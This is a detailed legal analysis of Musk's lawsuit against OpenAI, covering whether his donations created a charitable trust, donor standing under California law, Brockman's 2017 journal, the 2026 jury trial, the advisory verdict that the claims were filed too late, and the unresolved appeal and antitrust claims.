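### Whether the gifts came with conditions

Under California law, a charitable trust needs property, a charitable purpose, and a sign that the person giving the property (the settlor) intends to create a trust. OpenAI disputed the purpose element, citing the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law. Under the *Restatement*, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does.

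Musk testified in his deposition that he had donated on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that nobody had written these terms down as conditions of his gifts. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and Musk, who had access to them, had not objected. His lawyers could point only to commitments in OpenAI's certificate, its charter and other public documents, which apply to every donor's money. Toberoff attributed the lack of written conditions to the two men's relationship, which he said had been "built on trust".

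The trial did not fill this gap. Reece (2026), a blogger quoting TechCrunch's recap, noted that OpenAI's lawyers had asked every witness to describe specific restrictions on the donations, and none had done so. The witnesses included Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office; Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff; and Zilis. Birchall's failure to name a restriction matters most because he managed Musk's money and would have been the most likely to know of a written condition.

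In January, however, Gonzalez Rogers only had to decide whether a jury could believe Musk, and she held that it could. She also rejected the idea that, to create a trust, a donor must ask for something beyond the charity's existing mission. She reasoned that a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust even though such hospitals already do research.

The comparison is inexact. A gift for medical research limits what the hospital may spend the money on, ruling out a new parking garage, for example, but a gift on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source does not single out any of its activities. Musk's lawyers tried to avoid this problem by arguing that the rule about general gifts applies only to donors from the public, not to founders. The judge called that argument "novel, and unsupported" and did not rely on it.

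The nonprofit's duty to use its property for charity was never really in doubt. OpenAI's own motion cited a California decision holding that a charitable corporation's stated purposes bind all its assets. But OpenAI denied that Musk's gifts carried any extra duty that he personally could enforce.

This makes the nonprofit term the stronger of Musk's two. The open-source term was already weakly worded in the 2015 certificate, and an April 2020 amendment committed OpenAI only to "seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit. An amendment could not remove a condition already attached to earlier gifts, but Musk would first have to prove that his gifts came with a stronger promise than the one in the certificate.

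### What OpenAI did with the assets

The best evidence of diversion came from OpenAI's own testimony. After creating OpenAI, L.P. in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the for-profit arm, according to the order on FindLaw. The cap on investors' profits was "north of $250 billion", and Musk's lawyers called it "illusory". Microsoft's first investment also gave it an exclusive one-year license to one model, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year.

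OpenAI denied in its October motion that any such transformation had happened, but it did not ask for a ruling on this part of the trust claim. Its lawyers had answered more fully in a May letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that the nonprofit had received a capped equity stake for the assets it transferred, on top of its right to the remaining profits, and that an independent valuation had put the stake at fair market value. Local News Matters reported that Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant who traced Musk's donations, testified at trial that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission.

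Dudney's tracing is a good answer to any suggestion that someone pocketed Musk's money, but it does not address what happened to the technology the money helped build. The valuation does, and if it was sound, the nonprofit was paid fairly by the standards of 2019. But if there was a promise to keep the technology open, a fair price would not excuse breaking it.

The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties depended on what Microsoft knew. In March 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, read about Altman's commercial plans and wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing about the donors' motives, but he wrote this six years before the lawsuit and had no reason to help Musk. A 2022 document about restructuring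 OpenAI also listed removing the nonprofit from "formal control" as a goal.

Gonzalez Rogers sent that claim to trial. She ended the unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because Musk had given Microsoft nothing directly. She also ended the claim for interfering with a contract because Musk had given up the contract.

### Whether a donor can sue

Several legal scholars thought Musk should lose regardless of what OpenAI had done. *Sam Altman is 'perverting' OpenAI's mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* (Chan, Beaty and O'Brien, 2024) quotes Brakman Reiser as saying it would be "very worrisome" if every donor to a charity could sue its directors over how they ran it. Geeta Kohli Tewari, of Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor has no more say over a conversion than a parent has over a grown child's career. Samuel Brunson, a professor of nonprofit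 law, made the same point to Fortune in April 2026, saying that donors who dislike what a charity does can stop giving. He allowed one exception, for donors who were lied to when they gave.

These objections are sensible and describe the traditional rule well. Gonzalez Rogers thought that California had moved away from it. In *Holt* (1964), the state's Supreme Court held that someone with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, and not only the attorney general, may sue to enforce it. In *L.B. Research* (2005), an appeals court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship the donor had endowed. The current *Restatement*, from 2012, expressly lets settlors sue, which the second *Restatement*, from 1959, had barred.

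OpenAI replied that no California court had adopted that change. It also argued that the donor in *L.B. Research* had a contract under which UCLA would forfeit the money if it broke the terms, while Musk had kept no right to get anything back. Gonzalez Rogers correctly pointed out that the forfeited money would have gone to another University of California medical school, not to the donor, which considerably weakens OpenAI's distinction. But *Holt* mentioned donors only in passing, and OpenAI cited two federal trial-court decisions that had interpreted *L.B. Research* as it did. Her view of California law is reasonable, but an appeals court could easily disagree.

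Her two main rulings are also in some tension. Letting donors sue looks safe if the right is limited to those who gave for a specific purpose. But if the charity's existing mission can count as that purpose, a great many donors might qualify, which is close to what Brakman Reiser feared.

Musk's lawyers also relied on California's law on charitable solicitations, which requires a charity to use donations for the declared purposes for which it sought them. In their April 2026 trial brief, they argued that California law let Musk sue because OpenAI had solicited his gifts and then misused them, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). OpenAI answered that the argument had no legal or factual basis and asked the judge to keep it from the jury.

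This route would have avoided the question of what conditions Musk had set, because the law takes the purpose from the charity's own appeal for money. OpenAI had pointed out its two weaknesses in October. Courts had left enforcement of the law to the attorney general, and the law excludes appeals within a charity's own membership. Musk had described himself under oath as a member of OpenAI until February 2018. By then he had stopped his quarterly gifts and was paying only rent.

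### Brockman's journal and the messages of 2017

Musk's most vivid evidence came from discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This evidence mattered most to the fraud claim, which by then concerned what Altman and Brockman had told Musk in late 2017 and early 2018.

In September 2017, the founders' negotiations over a for-profit company were going badly. Musk gave the others an ultimatum to leave or continue with a nonprofit. Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called such emails "highly suggestive" but not enough for an injunction, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

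Brockman's private journal gave a different impression. That same month he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after a talk with Sutskever, he wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", by which he meant a for-profit company with a public mission. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched three months later "then it was a lie". He expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". After meeting Musk, he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert without him.

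OpenAI published longer extracts the day after the January ruling, in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). By its account, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit its staff. OpenAI says they never accepted because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and later set up a for-profit without him. In the line after the one about a lie, Brockman wrote that they should tell Musk they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". This supports the reading that he was working out how to avoid a false promise.

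That explains the "lie" passage well, but the rest less completely. Brockman's notes show that they told Musk they wanted to get more results and raise money in the nonprofit. This was true, but it left out that they would have preferred a company. OpenAI maintains that Musk and his staff knew about that preference. The journal is also much better evidence against Brockman than against Altman. In the November notes, Altman calls his views "weakly held" and says he mainly wants the other two to be happy.

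The longer extracts also weaken Musk's case. His lawyers had told the court that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor", and Gonzalez Rogers repeated part of that phrase in her order. In the full call notes, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp or an ordinary corporation. He said that the nonprofit should continue "in some form", but because he was planning that move in 2017, his claim that his gifts the year before had forbidden it is hard to believe.

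OpenAI says Musk also demanded majority ownership and full control, and told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Under one proposal, he would have filled four seats on a twelve-person board, with one each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk told the jury that his majority stake would have shrunk quickly as investors joined, Bloomberg reported.

By January 2018 Brockman was promising only that OpenAI would "try" its best to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI says that in the same month Musk backed a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a digital currency, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, and that he then changed his mind.

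OpenAI argued that Altman's word "enthusiastic" expressed a feeling, not a promise, and that Musk had not believed him. Musk had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and he had stopped his quarterly gifts in August, a month before the assurances. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the assurances could still amount to promissory fraud, and that the journal could show an intention to deceive. Musk had also kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020, which might mean that the assurances had persuaded him. She left those questions to the jury, along with whether Musk had met the filing deadline.

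Her reasoning is sound for that stage of a case, but it shows how little money the fraud claim involved. Musk paid just under $10 million in rent after leaving the board in February 2018. He had given most of the $38 million before he received the disputed assurances.

Other testimony was about character. Brockman admitted in his deposition that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motive that "definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer and briefly its interim chief executive during the 2023 board crisis, testified by video that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she said "no" when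 asked whether he had been telling the truth. Her testimony supports the old board's complaint that Altman was not candid and is a reason to doubt his word about 2017, but it does not concern the terms of Musk's gifts.

### The subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI also used discovery to investigate its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had questioned its restructuring, including Encode, which had filed the December 2024 brief supporting Musk's position, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas that October. He said Encode had taken Musk's side in court, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk.

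Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home. It demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning at the time for SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee who later testified at the trial, said publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

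OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk's money, because it was accusing him of using the courts and the press to harm a competitor. A narrow question about funding would have been enough. Calvin's messages to legislators about a state bill had no obvious connection to whether Musk's donations had created a trust.

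## The 2026 trial, the verdict and the appeal

Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Three of the twenty-six counts in Toberoff's November 2024 complaint went to trial: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against the OpenAI defendants, and aiding the breach against Microsoft. Fraud, the first count in his original federal complaint, was not among them. In a court filing of 10 April, OpenAI (2026) still listed fraud and constructive fraud among the claims set for trial, but neither remained by 25 April, when Fortune (2026) previewed the case.

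Without the fraud claims, Musk no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman had meant to deceive him, which had been the hardest part of Toberoff's case. Toberoff had left the main remaining claim, breach of charitable trust, out of his first federal complaint.

Steven Molo of MoloLamken, not Toberoff, led the trial for Musk, and most of what the jury heard from Musk's side was Molo's version of the argument. Toberoff also took part. *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* (Atkins, 2026) reported that on 1 May Gonzalez Rogers criticized him for drawing out "waste of time" testimony about the $97.4 billion bid. She also told him not to "throw young lawyers under the bus" by being slow to acknowledge his own role.

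The judge had split the trial into two phases, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). In the first, nine jurors would hear the evidence on liability and give an advisory verdict, which she could adopt or reject. She would decide on remedies herself.

### What each side told the jury

Molo's refrain was "You can't steal a charity." He conceded that the nonprofit still owned about a quarter of the business, but compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Because the comparison allows for a gift shop, it fits Toberoff's earlier concession that a for-profit arm is acceptable up to a point. It describes the 2019 transfer of the nonprofit's staff and technology fairly well,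 but it fits the company of 2026 less well because the nonprofit still appoints the directors of the business. Musk's side could point to Brockman's testimony that his own stake was worth about $30 billion as evidence of who had gained. Molo also spent hours on Altman's firing in 2023, and former directors Toner and McCauley described the old board's doubts about Altman's honesty.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this. By their account, he had demanded control, stopped paying when the others refused, and sued only after starting a competitor. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's trial lawyers, told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that the mission would not have been feasible without for-profit partnerships. Her argument explains why OpenAI needed a company, but it doesn't show whether the charity got enough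 for what it gave up. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's team, said that only Musk had testified to false promises in 2017 and 2018, and that every other witness who addressed them contradicted him, including Musk's own witnesses. Savitt is describing his own victory, and Brockman's journal is some evidence for Musk's side, but if none of Musk's own witnesses supported his account of a promise, that was a serious problem for his case.

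To hold Microsoft liable, the jury had to find that it actually knew of a breach and gave substantial help. Microsoft's lawyers said as little as they could. They argued that nobody had told the company of any conditions on Musk's gifts, and that its checks before investing had found none. Nadella testified that Musk had not called to object to any of three milestones in the partnership, although he had Nadella's personal number. The 2018 email in which Microsoft's Kevin Scott wondered what OpenAI's donors knew shows that at least one executive had doubts, but the claim required actual knowledge.

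### The safety argument and Stuart Russell

Musk's side also argued that it matters whether a charity controls AGI, because a company that owes its investors a return has reasons to release a system early, cut back on testing, and keep going when a cautious developer would stop. If rivals are under the same pressure, each has less room to slow down. A nonprofit board with no money at stake could stop, at least in principle. Musk's lawyers had relied on this idea in 2024, when they asked the court to keep OpenAI from abandoning its mission as a "safety-first charitable organization".

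Their expert on AI was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on the subject. Molo asked the judge what Russell could discuss in front of the jury. She replied that existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, was outside the scope of the trial. She had made clear early on that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

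Her decision makes sense given the claims that were left. The jurors had to consider what conditions came with Musk's gifts, whether OpenAI had broken them, and when he found out. Whether a company is careful with AI is a separate question from whether it honors its donors' conditions. Testimony about human extinction would have done little to help the jurors decide these issues, and could easily have distracted them.

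Safety was relevant in one narrower way, because the founders' fears help explain why they chose a nonprofit. Altman himself used this point against Musk, testifying that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". The argument that pressure from investors makes AGI more dangerous was also awkward for Musk, because it applies to xAI too. xAI is a commercial business and has since become part of SpaceX, which was planning to sell shares to the public. The argument might still be right, but Musk could not easily present himself as the person to act on it.

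### How $38 million became $134 billion

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. The far larger sums in the headlines came from a theory of disgorgement, which requires a defendant to give up wrongful gains regardless of how much the claimant lost. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, multiplied the current value of OpenAI's for-profit arm by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk's contributions. His estimates, which also covered Microsoft's gains, ranged from $79 billion to $134 billion.

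A rough calculation shows how the method produces such numbers. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, which would make the nonprofit's 26 percent worth about $222 billion. Musk supplied a little over a quarter of OpenAI's early donations, so a share proportional to his cash would be about $63 billion. Crediting him with half of the nonprofit's value, to reflect his ideas and reputation as well, would give $111 billion. These are not Wazzan's inputs, and he prepared his estimates months before the trial. But the calculation shows that the answer depends heavily on how much credit Musk gets for value that OpenAI's staff and later investors mostly built after he left.

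Some reports put the demand higher. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gave a figure of $150 billion without explaining its source. It may be a rounded or updated version of Wazzan's top estimate, since his estimates rise with OpenAI's valuation.

OpenAI's most damaging criticism was that the nonprofit itself would pay. When asked in his deposition how much of the OpenAI gains he had calculated belonged to the nonprofit, Wazzan answered, "All of it." He agreed that if Musk won, some of the nonprofit's economic interests would pass to Musk. The lawsuit would therefore have transferred tens of billions of dollars from the charity it was meant to protect to one of its donors.

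On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk's side changed its request. In an amended notice to the court, it asked for:

- all wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, to go to the nonprofit;
- Altman's removal from the nonprofit's board, and the removal of both Altman and Brockman as officers;
- the reversal of the October 2025 restructuring;
- an order holding OpenAI to its original commitments, with the court keeping authority over future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals.

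Toberoff told the *Wall Street Journal* that Musk "is not seeking a single dollar for himself". He said returning what had been taken from the charity was "the essence of his complaint from the outset". OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush" and pointed out that Musk's January notice had named him as the recipient. As late as March, Musk's lawyers had confirmed to the judge that they wanted the same remedy on all four claims then remaining.

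Toberoff has a point about Musk's intentions, because Musk had promised in his first lawsuit to give any damages to charity. But the January request would still have let Musk take the money from this charity and choose where it went.

The new request suited Toberoff's public argument much better, but it was harder to defend in court. Wazzan had not calculated what Altman, Brockman or any other OpenAI defendant had gained, and the nonprofit could not repay itself. Recovering money on the nonprofit's behalf also looked like the kind of claim Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed for lack of standing. OpenAI cited a California law under which only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director. The request for continuing supervision was open to the objection she had raised in February 2025, when she told Toberoff that his injunction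 would have her running the business.

Musk's side had also weakened the case for undoing the restructuring. Its nonprofit expert, David Schizer, testified that he was concerned about earlier transactions, not the 2025 one. Molo told the judge that the attorneys general had "nothing to do with the issues in the case", although they had spent more than a year reviewing the 2025 transaction.

### Counting back three years

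The time limit for suing over a breach of charitable trust is three years. Toberoff filed the federal complaint on 5 August 2024, so the cutoff was 5 August 2021. If Musk knew, or should have known, about the breach before that date, he sued too late.

| Date | Event | Position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its for-profit arm | Before the cutoff |
| July 2019 | Microsoft becomes involved, with a first investment of $1 billion | Before the cutoff |
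| 2020 | Microsoft gets an exclusive license to GPT-3; Musk complains on Twitter that Microsoft has essentially captured OpenAI | Before the cutoff |
| 2022 | Musk discovers the full extent of the change, by his account | After the cutoff |
| 2023 | Microsoft invests a further $10 billion | After the cutoff |

If the breach was the creation of the for-profit arm, and Musk knew enough about it in March 2019, his deadline to sue was March 2022. If the breach was the 2023 investment, he had until 2026 and sued in time. Counting from his first lawsuit, in February 2024, would move the cutoff back to February 2021, but every event in the table would stay on the same side of it.

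Musk said that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until the 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that he dated his discovery to 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest. His argument was reasonable, because a capped company under a charity's control might be lawful in 2019 and still go too far later, and Toberoff had always described the issue as one of degree. Gonzalez Rogers had also noted in 2025 that Altman's email about the first for-profit entity did not concern the nonprofit's own status. Musk's claim about the caps is doubtful, though, because OpenAI was still planning to remove them in late 2024.

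The larger difficulty was that Musk had complained about much the same thing on Twitter years earlier. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen ended his closing argument by telling the jurors, "Just remember the tweet." The test includes what Musk should have known, so the tweet matters even though it doesn't prove he knew every term of Microsoft's deal. He had publicly said that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, which gave him good reason to look into it.

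The deadline also created a problem for Musk's lawyers, because the more obvious they made OpenAI's early betrayal look, the harder it became to explain why he had waited. Eddy said that OpenAI's defense on the deadline largely overlapped with its defense on the merits. In both, OpenAI argued that Musk had known for years that the mission would need billions of dollars and had himself pushed for a for-profit under his control. Brockman's journal was of limited help to Musk's lawyers on the deadline. Musk could not have read it before the lawsuit, but it mostly shows what Brockman was thinking, and the deadline depended on when Musk could have learned what OpenAI was doing with the charity's assets.

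Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to end the case on this ground, so the question went to the jury.

### The verdict of 18 May

The jurors began deliberating on the morning of Monday, 18 May. Meanwhile, Gonzalez Rogers opened the remedies phase, and Wazzan took the stand. He had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had reached a verdict, after less than two hours of deliberation. All nine jurors found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late.

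The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed the claims. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. She added that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). They made no finding on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. They also did not decide OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense, that Musk should lose because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

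Three reports agree that Microsoft won but differ on why. Daily Journal wrote that the jury found that the claim against the company was also brought too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors did not need to reach that claim. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* likewise reported that the claim failed as a matter of law after the findings on OpenAI.

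Toberoff gave reporters a one-word comment as he left the courtroom, "Appeal." He later compared the verdict to the Siege of Charleston and the Battle of Bunker Hill, American defeats in a war the Americans won. "And this one is not over," he said, as quoted in *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. He also warned about start-ups that begin as charities, a concern Irell's lawyers had raised in Musk's first complaint. Musk went further on X, writing that the judge had given people "a free license to loot charities" as long as they hid the looting for a few years.

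Musk's version misstates the rule. The "should have known" test is meant for secret looting, since the time limit for suing does not start until a reasonable person could have found out. OpenAI won because the jury thought Musk could have found out in time. Toberoff's worry is more serious, because a charity can change gradually and in public. If each step looks minor, a donor may not see a reason to sue until the deadline for the most important step has passed.

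"It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one," Savitt told reporters. He said the jury had found that Musk sat on his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. That goes beyond what the jurors decided, because they made no finding about Musk's motives. Savitt is right that the question was factual and that the jurors must have rejected Musk's account of what he knew and when. But they could have done so and still believed that OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Molo noted afterward that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust".

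### Whether Musk appealed, and the claims left over

Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" and that a precedent for looting charities would be "incredibly destructive", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Neither is a legal error that an appeals court could correct. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk would do better to argue that she gave the jury the wrong legal test for when the limitations period begins. Even then, OpenAI could ask the appeals court to uphold the result because a donor had no standing to sue.

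Musk also could not appeal right away without permission, because a party must usually wait until the court has dealt with the whole case, and parts of this one were still open. By 22 May, he had asked Gonzalez Rogers to allow an interlocutory appeal, meaning one before the case is over, and OpenAI had opposed the request. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that he has filed an appeal in this case, or of the legal grounds he would use. The Decoder used "appeals" in its headline, but the article described only his announcement. xAI did file an appeal in July 2026, but in a separate lawsuit against OpenAI, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

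The claims that Gonzalez Rogers had put on hold, including xAI's allegation of an investor boycott, were also unresolved after the verdict. Savitt said in May that OpenAI's motion to dismiss them was pending. Gonzalez Rogers remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry", and Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought the trial testimony about competition would make the allegations harder to prove. But on 10 July, Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the claims.

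OpenAI's counterclaims over the $97.4 billion bid were also still open in May, after Musk failed to get them dismissed. There appears to be no public report of a trial, settlement or final ruling on either set of claims since the July order.
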